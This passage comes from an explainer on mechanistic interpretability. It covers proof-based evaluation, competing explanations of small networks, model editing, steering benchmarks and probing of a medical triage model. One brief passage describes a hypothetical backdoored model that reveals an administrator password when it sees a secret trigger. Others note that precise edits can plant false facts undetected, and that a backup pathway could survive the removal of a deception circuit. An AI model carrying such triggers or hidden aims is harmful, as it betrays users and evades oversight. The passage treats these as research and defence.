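Many correct predictions still leave some inputs untested, but a proof can cover every input. The proof for the two-ReLU network takes two lines. If *x* is zero or more, then *h*₁ is *x* and *h*₂ is 0, so the output is *x*. If *x* is negative, then *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is −*x*, so the output is −*x*. The proof can cover infinitely many numbers in two lines only because it uses the explanation.

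Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried the same thing with networks that had learned a task by themselves. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. Each had a single attention head, which attended about 3.4 times as strongly to any number as to the next smaller one and copied what it attended to.

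The researchers turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies. Each is a program that takes a model's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. Where the explanation doesn't cover part of a model, the proof must assume that this part lowers accuracy as much as it could, which the researchers call a "pessimal ablation". The table gives the average results for four strategies.

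| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | About 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use only the model's division into three paths and the fact that order hardly matters | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick that uses how little some parts vary | About 2 million | 34.9% |

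Trying every input gives the best guarantee but requires no understanding of the model, so a proved bound is evidence for an explanation only if the proof is much shorter than an exhaustive check. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more knowledge of the mechanism. In their explanation, attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number. When they compared proofs of similar length across models, the guarantees were better for models that fitted this description more closely. This is the most direct evidence that a bound can measure how true an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity, however researchers arrived at it.

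An explanation can be true even if the guarantee it yields is weak. The models were right nearly every time, so most of the gap between 70.2% and 99.92% comes from worst-case assumptions in the proof. A simplified description of a network has small errors at each step. These mostly don't build up in the real network, but a proof has to assume that they do unless it includes a reason why they don't. For some proof strategies, this assumption reduced the guarantee to about 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If they are right, proofs may be infeasible for large models even when people understand the main mechanism well. Their own models had one layer and no MLPs, and the proofs brought no major new insight into them. They suggest estimating typical errors instead of assuming the worst, which is close to what ARC, one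 of the project's funders, has been trying to do with its tiny networks.

### Five things to report about an explanation

Researchers who use different tests can't easily compare their results, and they can choose the test that makes their method look best. Barez and colleagues propose that researchers always report on the same five dimensions, along with failures and comparisons with simple baselines.

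| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match what happens when researchers change the parts? | Correlation between the scores and the measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of lost performance that the parts recover |
| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement between random seeds, or between paraphrases of a prompt |
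| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Effect on the behaviour as a share of the effects on all behaviours tested |
| Human interpretability | Do people understand the explanation and can they use it? | Improvement in people's predictions when they have the explanation |

A part may be necessary for a behaviour only because the model needs it for everything. Specificity tests for this by measuring the share of the total drop in scores that falls on the target behaviour when the part is ablated. If ablating a circuit lowers a model's score by 6 points on the target behaviour and by 2 points on each of two unrelated ones, the circuit's specificity is 6/10, or 0.6. A circuit that the model needed equally for all three would get 0.33.

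An explanation can be easy for people to understand and still be false. Barez and colleagues warn that the field tends to reward persuasive explanations instead of faithful ones, which was Hempel's worry about the feeling of understanding. Their measures test whether an explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs or repair its errors, which is better than asking people whether it seems clear. But even Rosa's false rule for the clock network would let people predict the network's behaviour perfectly.

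Barez and colleagues describe their framework as a starting point. They accept that other measures might be as good, that the thresholds for success are somewhat arbitrary, and that testing all five dimensions, especially with human volunteers, may take too many resources for large studies. A more basic limitation is that most of the measures test whether researchers have found the right parts, not whether they are right about what the parts do. Someone who believed that the two-ReLU network outputs the larger of its units could score perfectly on completeness, necessity and sufficiency, and could predict every output. Only an interchange test would expose the mistake, and the framework includes such tests under causal validity.

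## When different explanations fit the same evidence

A single patch refuted the claim that the two-ReLU network outputs the larger of its units, but the formula already gave the right answer. We have no such answer to check against for a real network, so it helps to know how standard methods perform on a complicated system that people already understand.

### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then moves or adds numbers held in small stores called registers. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors, record the activity of each one, and disable any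 of them. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled each transistor in a simulated chip in turn, by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether each of three video games still drew its first frame. For 1,560 transistors this stopped all three games, for 1,565 it stopped none, and for 186 it stopped exactly one. Those 186 belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, but a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from the result that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong.

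Recording the transistors' activity was no more informative. Some transistors' activity varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. When Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of the whole chip into six signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real, but finding them does little to explain how the chip processes information. A method for tracing influence between regions detected the registers' influence on the accumulator, where the chip keeps its running result, but missed some of the accumulator's influence on the registers.

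Complete access to a neural network isn't enough to understand it. Ablations and probes can produce orderly, repeatable results that fit a wrong account as well as the right one. Jonas and Kording's study doesn't show that networks can't be understood, though. They only watched the games start up, and couldn't choose which instructions the chip ran. They think the damage experiments would have meant much more with that control, and that someone who suspected the chip contained adders could have searched for them. Interpretability researchers can choose their inputs and test a proposed algorithm directly. But they usually lack a textbook description of the system, which Jonas and Kording used to tell which of their results were misleading.

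### Three accounts of the same shuffles

Small networks trained on pure mathematics are about as close as the field gets to studying a task that is fully understood. For example, rearranging five cards in one fixed way and then in a second fixed way has the same effect as some single rearrangement. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, which makes 14,400 ordered pairs, and a small network can learn to name the single rearrangement for every pair. Mathematicians call a set with an operation like this a group. The hours on a clock face also form a group under addition, although the order matters only for the cards.

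The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron adds two numbers, one determined by the first shuffle and the other by the second, and applies ReLU to the sum. The output layer combines the neurons' outputs into a score for each of the 120 possible answers. Three teams have explained how this works.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, started from the clock-arithmetic network, which turns hours into rotations. Any group has something similar, a way of assigning a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combination. They proposed that the network looks up the matrices for shuffles *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer *c* the score

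tr(ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*)⁻¹)

where ρ(*a*) is the matrix for *a*, and tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The trace is largest when *c* is the right answer, because the three matrices then cancel out.

The evidence looked strong. In the network Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, just two families of matrices accounted for nearly everything in the lookup tables and for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. They could recover the product matrices almost exactly from the hidden layer, and when they ablated the more important family's products there, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing. Ablating what they considered noise did no harm. They concluded that all their networks used this algorithm, though the matrices differed between networks.

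Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that the numbers a neuron adds take only a few distinct values. In their worked example, the neuron helps to establish whether the two shuffles together move the card in place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some place *i*, and the second brings the card in some place *j* to place 1. The neuron's activation comes to

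ReLU(2*i* − 2*j*)

which is zero if *i* = *j*, meaning that the card does end up in place 1. It is also zero if *i* is smaller than *j*, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. If both are at zero, the card went from 5 to 1. Twenty-five facts of this kind, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify the combined shuffle. Mathematicians call a set of shuffles that share such a property a coset.

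Stander and colleagues also ran ablations, and removing every neuron that didn't fit their pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. They also tested a riskier prediction. If a neuron distinguishes zero from everything else, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should lower the loss, since one neuron could then do what had taken two. The loss fell to a tiny fraction of its previous value.

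They argued that most of the earlier evidence fits their account equally well. A network that counts how many cosets a candidate shares with the right answer will produce scores that correlate with the trace formula, even if it never multiplies a matrix. They searched for matrix multiplication and found it only in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1.

### How proofs exposed the gaps

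In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how ReLUs could multiply matrices. The coset account specifies when a neuron's two numbers cancel, but many different choices of numbers would cancel in the same cases, and some would make a bad network. It also leaves the output layer mostly unspecified.

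The missing piece was a small set of vectors that the matrices rearrange. The most important family of matrices has five of these vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and each matrix rearranges them as its shuffle rearranges the cards. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, and the network needs neurons for all 25 pairs. When they are all present, a candidate answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, not on which two shuffles went in. So a network that followed this pattern exactly and got one pair of shuffles right would get every pair of shuffles right.

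To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs of accuracy, a method Gross and colleagues had used on networks that find the largest number. They used an account to build an idealised network, then compared two quantities for each pair of shuffles: the margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above any other, and how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones. The proof guarantees a right answer from the real network only where the margin is larger.

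They tried this on 100 trained networks, all about 100% accurate. The coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network, because the possible error was always larger than the preference. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every pair.

For roughly half of the networks, however, Wu and colleagues' account also guaranteed nothing. Many of these networks turned out to lack neurons for some of the pairs or to break another condition of the account. The failed proofs revealed these exceptions, so Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks.

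They acknowledge that, here too, a weak guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is false. They did more to undermine the earlier evidence when they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account cannot be right, and the results went in the same direction. The original results therefore did little to confirm the coset account, though different results could have refuted it.

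The new account also explained why networks learn one of the available families much more often than another with matrices of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the common family and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the common family and 100 for the rare one. The account deserves some extra credit for this, because nobody built it to fit that fact.

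Closer study settled the dispute by showing what each explanation had left out. Without it, the two could easily have looked like the same explanation in different mathematical languages, and the choice between them like a matter of taste. Few disputes about language models will be so easy to settle. This network had one hidden layer, mathematicians understand its task completely, and researchers could test every possible input.

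### Forty-five thousand explanations of six neurons

The shuffle teams compared two or three explanations that people happened to think of. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) listed explanations systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to see how many would pass the field's usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Each explanation had to specify which logic gates (AND, OR and so on) the network combines, and where.

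| Strategy | What they searched | What passed |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit, then interpret it | All circuits, and possible gates for each neuron | 85 circuits, with about 536 interpretations each |
| Choose an algorithm, then look for it | Two algorithms, in all possible places | Both algorithms, in 159 places altogether |

A circuit passed if it computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. An algorithm passed if every interchange intervention had the predicted result. In total, more than 45,000 explanations passed for a network with six hidden neurons. In larger networks, with up to five neurons in each hidden layer, the median for the circuit strategy rose to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions.

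Having several explanations is sometimes less worrying than it sounds, because more than one can be true. A network can contain two circuits that would each produce the behavior alone. Méloux and colleagues count these as incompatible explanations, but a fuller explanation would include both.

Conflicting interpretations of a single neuron are harder to dismiss. For example, a neuron might add two binary inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. Someone who counts any activation above 0.5 as "on" will call it an OR gate, and someone who sets the threshold at 1.5 will call it an AND gate. Either label can be valid as long as the labels on the other neurons are consistent with it.

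Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may not have this problem, but think anyone who believes so should show why. They could not list every circuit in a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 circuits that worked in its last few layers alone.

### Translations that do the work themselves

An interchange intervention needs a translation between the network's activations and the variables of the proposed algorithm. Geiger and colleagues searched for a suitable rotation of the activations. A rotation is fairly simple, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require the translation to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* what happens if any reversible function is allowed.

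If the translation can be as elaborate as needed, then under fairly mild assumptions a perfect one provably exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that performs the task. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, so the activations at any layer identify the input. The translation can therefore identify the input, compute the answer the algorithm would give after a swap, and set the activations to make the network give that answer. Among other things, the network must also have enough neurons, and some setting of each layer must produce each possible answer. Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task can pass the test, so passing doesn't show how the network works.

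The proof doesn't show that anyone could find such a translation in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They used the indirect-object task, in which a model has to choose the correct name from two. The proposed algorithm has a single internal variable, which records the order of the names. When the translations were small neural networks, the algorithm matched language models that had failed to learn the task. It even matched models with random weights, with 100% accuracy on examples that weren't used to train the translation.

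How complex the translation has to be is still evidence about what the model has learned. For a model with 410 million weights, an eight-layer translation worked almost perfectly at every stage of training. Simpler translations began to work as training went on, and a linear one, which can do little more than rotate the activations, was nearly perfect only at the end. So when a linear translation works, that is evidence that the model has learned something, but an elaborate one may work only because of what the translation itself learned. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

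Even simple translations can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that change activations along chosen directions only. They showed that such a patch can make a model behave as if a feature had changed, while working through a pathway that normally lies dormant. A network with three activations can illustrate this. For an input *x*, let

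*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*, output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The output always equals *x*, which reaches it through *h*₃. The network doesn't use *h*₁, and *h*₂ never changes. If we patch a run on 2 with the value from a run on 6, but only along the direction in which *h*₁ and *h*₂ increase together, each gets half the difference of 4, so *h*₁ becomes 4 and *h*₂ becomes 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 2 = 6, as if the patch had found where the network stores *x*. But the patch combined an activation that the network doesn't use with one that never carries any information. Patching *h*₁ and *h*₂ separately exposes the mistake, because neither patch changes the output.

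Makelov and colleagues conclude that this kind of patching needs further evidence, not that researchers should give it up. According to Méloux and colleagues, the developers of the rotation search replied that explanations found by their method still let people predict and manipulate the model. That is a fair defence if people only want prediction and manipulation, but it doesn't show that the model uses the patched direction.

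### Readable features in networks that learned nothing

Random weights are also a useful check on sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. Another language model then wrote a label for each of 100 features from every autoencoder, and tried to use the label to recognise the words on which the feature was active.

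In many settings the labels worked about as well for the scrambled models as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. The autoencoders also rebuilt activations about as accurately for the scrambled models. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of words, so the scoring wasn't broken.

The labels on the scrambled models were accurate too. Text has structure of its own, and Heap and colleagues suspect that a random network preserves much of it. The scrambled models had many features that were active on one particular word, which makes them easy to label. In the trained models, features in later layers tended to be active on a wider range of words, as expected if they represented something more abstract. The usual scores don't measure this difference, so a finding that 90% of a model's features have accurate labels doesn't by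 itself show that any of them reflect what the model learned.

### Which remedies matter for control

Researchers have several ways to deal with rival explanations, and their value depends on what the explanation is for.

Comparing results with a random network takes little work, and Heap and colleagues want it to become routine. The comparison matters a great deal to an auditor looking for something that training put into a model, such as a hidden aim, because a feature that would also appear in a random network can't be evidence of such an aim. It matters less to an engineer who has found a direction that steers the model as intended, because steering that works on new inputs and does no damage elsewhere is useful whether or not a random network has a similar direction.

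Restricting the translation to rotations mostly helps in finding the true explanation, because it keeps the test from becoming trivial. But it also assumes that models store information in straight directions, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they don't always. An engineer could use a more complicated translation if it gave reliable control. She would only need to make sure that the model, not the translation, was computing the answers, since a translation that gets the right answers from random weights could produce them without the model.

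Preferring simple explanations helps with control only because fewer parts are easier to change. Simplicity is a weaker guide to truth than people hope. Méloux and colleagues found that it could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why anyone should reject a completely different explanation for having one more neuron. Wu and colleagues make better use of simplicity in their proofs, because a short proof with a strong guarantee shows that the explanation captures most of what determines the network's answers.

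The remaining option is to accept several explanations. This is harmless for control as long as they agree about every planned change. If they disagree about one, it makes sense to test that change and see which is right. The danger is a disagreement that nobody notices until later. In the network with three activations, the patch works only because the output gives *h*₂ a weight of 2, which doesn't affect the output on ordinary inputs. Further training that shrinks unused weights could remove that weight without affecting the network's normal answers, and the engineer would then lose control. An engineer who knew that the network actually uses *h*₃ wouldn't have relied on *h*₂.

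### Whether there is one correct explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the explanation a network contains is unique. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide up a network, and they expect researchers to need several models of it that don't reduce to one another. These views conflict less than they seem to, because an account of single neurons and an account of whole layers can both be true. Méloux and colleagues deliberately excluded such cases by comparing explanations with the same purpose and level of detail.

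They also raise the possibility that some explanations of networks are like the two formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but always make the same predictions. No experiment could choose between such explanations. But the known cases don't look like this. Researchers can set every activation in a network to any value and see what follows, so two explanations that disagree about the effect of some change can't both be right. The shuffle networks seemed to support two rival algorithms until someone worked out what all the neurons did together. And the neuron with activations of 0, 1 and 2 adds its inputs, so it isn't really an OR gate or an AND gate.

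## Whether knowing a mechanism lets people change behaviour

An engineer doesn't need the one correct explanation of a model if she can use the one she has to work out what to change. Meng and colleagues tried this approach in 2022 with rank-one model editing (ROME), which finds where a model stores a fact and then rewrites the weights there. They used it to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

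### Editing a fact where it seems to be stored

Barez and colleagues explain ROME with an imaginary web service whose model gives away the administrator's password whenever a prompt starts with a secret trigger. Engineers use a form of patching called causal tracing to find which layer stores the association between the trigger and the password. They run a prompt containing the trigger and record the activations. They run it again with random noise added to the input, which stops the model from giving the password. They repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring the recorded activation of a single MLP layer. They conclude that the association is stored in the layer whose restoration does most to bring the password back.

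In the second step, the engineers change that layer's output weights *W*:

*W* ← *W* + *u* *v*ᵀ

Here *u* and *v* are lists of numbers. When an activation *k* reaches these weights, the edit adds *u* multiplied by *v*·*k*, a single number that measures how closely *k* lines up with *v*. The engineers choose *v* to line up with the activation the trigger produces, and *u* to make the model end its reply. If *v*·*k* is 1 for the trigger and 0.3 for a harmless prompt, the edit also adds 0.3*u* for the harmless prompt, which the engineers did not intend. The edit also pushes the model towards the same output whatever the user is asking, which is probably why the edited model gave Rome as Obama's birthplace when the prompt had mentioned the Eiffel Tower.

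Edits of this kind often worked, but their success doesn't seem to have depended on tracing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues compared how strongly tracing implicated a layer with how well an edit at that layer replaced the fact, and found almost no relation. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing gave little sign of the fact. Which layer the researchers edited predicted success far better than the tracing results did.

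Tracing may still have correctly identified where the information travels. Every layer of a transformer adds its output to the same running total, so edits in many different places can override the original information. Finding that information therefore does little to help an engineer choose where an edit would work best. Its location would be more useful for deleting it, because an override leaves the original information in the weights.

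ROME and its successor MEMIT often damaged a model's general abilities. According to Barez and colleagues, AlphaEdit (2025) and CrispEdit (2026) have largely reduced this damage while making the edits themselves more effective. Both draw on findings that knowledge occupies only a small part of the space of possible activations. In the formula, this leaves room to choose *v* so that *v*·*k* is close to zero for the facts a model should keep. Understanding did improve control here, but the useful discovery was about how models represent knowledge in general, not where they store a particular fact. More precise edits also help anyone who wants to plant a false fact, because they are harder to notice. Orgad and colleagues count targeted repairs among the most actionable results of interpretability, yet describe them as "not yet fully practical".

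### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Someone who wants a model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge can steer its activations or just ask it to. Researchers had no large test comparing the two methods until *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). *AxBench* takes its concepts from the labels of existing sparse autoencoder features, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "programming code contains syntax errors". It samples 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in a Gemma model with two billion weights and two in one with nine billion.

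For each concept, they had a language model write a small training set of 144 examples, half of them texts that express the concept. The methods that learn from examples used these to find a direction or adjust the weights. The model then answered ten ordinary instructions while the method pushed the concept into its replies. Five of the instructions served to choose the strength of the push and the other five to test it. A judge, also a language model, gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it brought in the concept (*c*), followed the instruction (*i*) and read as fluent text (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

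score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

or zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent reply that raves about the bridge and ignores the question scores 0, while one that gets 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. The formula therefore penalises the commonest failure of steering, which is to get the concept in at the expense of everything else.

Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive, and even a simple difference between average activations beat them. The only activation-based method that came close to fine-tuning was a new one, ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction by training it both to detect the concept and to produce it. Orgad and colleagues note that interpretability findings inspired the family of methods it belongs to. A second part of the benchmark tested whether methods could detect a concept in a text, and included trick cases that use the same word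 in another sense. Methods that read activations, including the difference between averages, did best on this part, so access to the internals helped more with recognising a concept than with producing it.

The steering test suits prompting well, because people train language models to follow requests such as bringing up a named topic. Wu and colleagues want an alternative to prompting and fine-tuning partly because users can talk a model out of its instructions and further training can undo fine-tuning. The test uses ordinary instructions and no hostile user, so it doesn't show which method would hold up better.

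The gap has since narrowed. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, call their work a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They found that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. So part of the earlier failure came from how the features were chosen and labelled. But fine-tuning was only second best in AxBench, so matching it would still leave prompting ahead. The supervision also removes some of the appeal of sparse autoencoders, which were supposed to find concepts without anyone supplying answers.

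### A medical model that missed more than half the hazards

Prompting can't help much when nobody knows what to ask for, or when the model already has the right instructions and still makes mistakes. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied the second problem in *Interpretability without actionability*. They asked language models to read messages about patients and decide whether each contained a hazard that needed action, such as a dangerous combination of drugs. Doctors had judged 144 of the 400 messages hazardous. A physician wrote 200 of the messages for the study, and 132 of these were hazardous. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, and only 12 of these were hazardous.

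Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. Basu and colleagues then trained probes on its activations, and the best one had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 98.2%. This means that the probe would score a random hazardous case higher than a random harmless one 98.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Basu and colleagues tried four ways to make the model's answers distinguish hazards as well as its activations do. One used a second model, Steerling-8B, which routes part of its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts that people can turn up or down.

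| Intervention | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard concepts | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switching off random concepts, for comparison | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising sparse autoencoder features | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a "caught minus missed" direction at layer 22, strength 5 | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
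| Adding a "caught minus missed" direction at layer 23, strength 10 | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The last method gave the best result, correcting 24% of the misses. Its direction is the average activation on hazards that Qwen caught minus the average on those it missed. The method in the row above is almost the same but is applied one layer earlier. At a strength of 1, each method corrected exactly as many cases as it spoiled. For Steerling, switching hazard concepts off helped more than turning them up. Switching off random concepts corrected even more misses, so the concept labels had no detectable benefit.

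Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's internal knowledge and its behaviour. They subtract the share of hazards the model caught (45%) from the probe's AUROC (98%), but these numbers measure different things. A fairer comparison is the share of the 400 cases each got right, which was about 96% for the probe and 70% for the model.

Some of the remaining gap may come from the way the cases were collected. The reported score pools two halves of the dataset, and nearly all the hazards are in the half that a physician wrote. A probe that detected only which half a message came from would therefore have an AUROC of about 83% and classify 80% of the cases correctly. The probe's AUROC was also 96% at the first of Qwen's 28 layers, nearly as high as at its best layer. A classifier that works so early is probably relying on something simple like vocabulary, not on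 a medical judgement that the model computes but leaves out of its answer.

The count of misses is uncertain too. A program checked whether Qwen had raised the alarm by looking for phrases such as "call your doctor". But the prompt said that a care coordinator was reading, so Qwen often advised contacting "the patient's healthcare provider", which the program didn't count. A broader search raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%, so about half of the 79 misses were counted wrongly. Basu and colleagues point out that the same program graded the replies with and without steering, so the comparison between them is fair. But some of the 19 corrections may only be changes of wording, and the direction itself may partly represent the difference between two ways of giving the same advice.

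The sparse autoencoder was unlikely to work because it had so little training data. No ready-made one existed for this model, so the researchers trained their own on the 400 cases. These provided 62,662 activations for learning 16,384 features, fewer than four per feature. Raising the 20 features most associated with hazards changed no outcomes, and neither did raising random ones. Basu and colleagues suspect that later layers compensated for the change, but the result would be the same if the features were meaningless.

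Even the best result needs some caution, because the researchers built the direction from the same hazards they tested it on. They also ran out of computing time before trying a random direction at strength 10. At strength 5, a random direction did more harm than good while theirs gained ten cases, so their direction probably contains something relevant. The comparison doesn't count harmless messages that steering may have turned into false alarms.

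Basu and colleagues suggest a simpler use for the probe, flagging messages for a person to check. This would not change the model, but it might still give a clinic most of what it wanted if the probe works on new messages.

### Why information inside a model may not change its answers

A model can carry information that it never uses, as the two-ReLU network carried the sign of its input. Some of the information a probe uses also comes from its own training. Qwen's activations certainly represent the names of drugs and symptoms, but Qwen may never have combined them. The probe learned from the doctors' verdicts which combinations are dangerous. The direction that best separated hazards from harmless messages was at an angle of about 60 degrees to the one that separated caught hazards from missed ones. So what determines whether Qwen flags a hazard only partly overlaps with what a probe would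 use to detect it.

Backup pathways are another cause. Suppose one part of a network outputs *A*, which is normally 1, a second part outputs ReLU(1 − *A*), and the network adds the two. The second part then normally outputs 0, and the total is 1. If a researcher removes the first part, the second part's output rises to 1 and the total stays the same. Removing only the second part also changes nothing. Someone who tested the parts one at a time would conclude that neither matters, but removing both reduces the total to 0. Erramilli proves that no number of measurements on single parts can identify a pure interaction between two parts, so researchers have to test combinations. Barez and colleagues worry that a team could remove a circuit for deception and report success while a backup takes over.

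An intervention can also reach its target and disturb something else. Erramilli studied this with a small transformer trained on sequences from two independent hidden processes, an artificial set-up in which researchers can calculate exactly what a perfect reader would believe about each process after every token. A controller estimated the model's belief about the first process and adjusted the activations to move that belief towards a chosen value. Erramilli tried ten estimators of different quality and kept everything else fixed. In this setting, better estimates of the model's belief gave better control, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

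He then mixed some of the second belief into both the estimate and the push. The error on the target still fell from 25.02 to 4.81, not far above the 3.56 achieved with exact knowledge of the target alone. But the movement of the second belief, which the controller was supposed to leave alone, more than doubled, so the intervention would have seemed successful to anyone who looked only at the target.

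Finally, a steering direction that works on one set of inputs may not work on others. Barez and colleagues cite studies by Tan and colleagues (2024) and Heindrich and colleagues (2025) in which directions often became less effective on related tasks. They take this as a sign that the directions capture surface patterns in the examples used to build them. For instance, a direction that reduces toxic language on standard tests might do nothing about new slang or insults in another language. Later work has found some directions that generalise better. But developers who rely on a direction have to keep checking it, because no error message appears when it stops working. Barez and colleagues recommend using steering alongside other methods such as editing, not as a safety measure by itself.

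*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six tests that would expose many of these problems. The table applies them to the best intervention on Qwen.

| Test | Question | Result in the triage study |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Does behaviour reach the target? | For 24% of the misses |
| Reversal | Does the opposite push undo the effect? | Not tested |
| Dose response | Does a stronger push have a larger effect? | Yes: net gains of 0, 10 and 15 cases at strengths 1, 5 and 10 |
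| Feedback | Can a controller hit a chosen value by adjusting only the strength? | Not tested |
| Preservation | Does other behaviour stay the same? | 4 of 65 correct detections lost, false alarms not counted |
| Reuse | Does it work on unseen prompts? | Not tested |

The last two matter most for control in the full sense, but they are easy to omit because a paper can show a striking change in behaviour without them.

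### Removing a concept and tracing a fault

Some changes based on a model's internals have worked better. PISCES, a method Gur-Arieh and colleagues published in 2025, removes a concept from a model's weights, whereas fine-tuning usually only suppresses it.

As Barez and colleagues describe it, PISCES starts by finding the sparse autoencoder features that represent the concept, such as biological toxins. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of fixed lists of numbers stored in its weights, and the autoencoder can break down each list into features as it does an activation. If one list comes out as 2 × "toxins" + 1 × "glassware", PISCES makes the first coefficient negative and puts the list back together, perhaps as −2 × "toxins" + 1 × "glassware". Whenever the model uses the edited list, the list then pushes the layer's output away from the concept instead of towards it, and the model's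 information about glassware stays the same.

The edited models scored close to chance on the removed concepts and kept their general abilities. PISCES also did less damage to other knowledge than the methods it was compared with. Nanda's team had poor results using sparse autoencoders for unlearning, so how people use the features seems to matter a great deal. Barez and colleagues warn, however, that certain prompts may still bring out some of the removed knowledge, and nothing would alert the developer.

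An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. When one user wrote in English that they were drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, the model replied in Russian. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause with a tool that describes a model's activations in words. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. Anthropic's system card for the model also reports that a sparse autoencoder feature for Russia became active at the word "next". In five conversations, each answered in a different language, the tool's descriptions kept referring to the language of the eventual reply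 and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

The model seemed to have learned to guess each user's "real" native language from faint clues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that these data caused the behaviour. The match is good evidence for that, because the researchers predicted an odd kind of error before they found it. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the faulty examples and see whether the switching stops. The system card says only that the problem occurred in earlier versions and describes no fix, so the diagnosis is better documented than any repair. A plain search for English prompts with replies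 in other languages might also have found the examples, but only if someone already suspected the training data.

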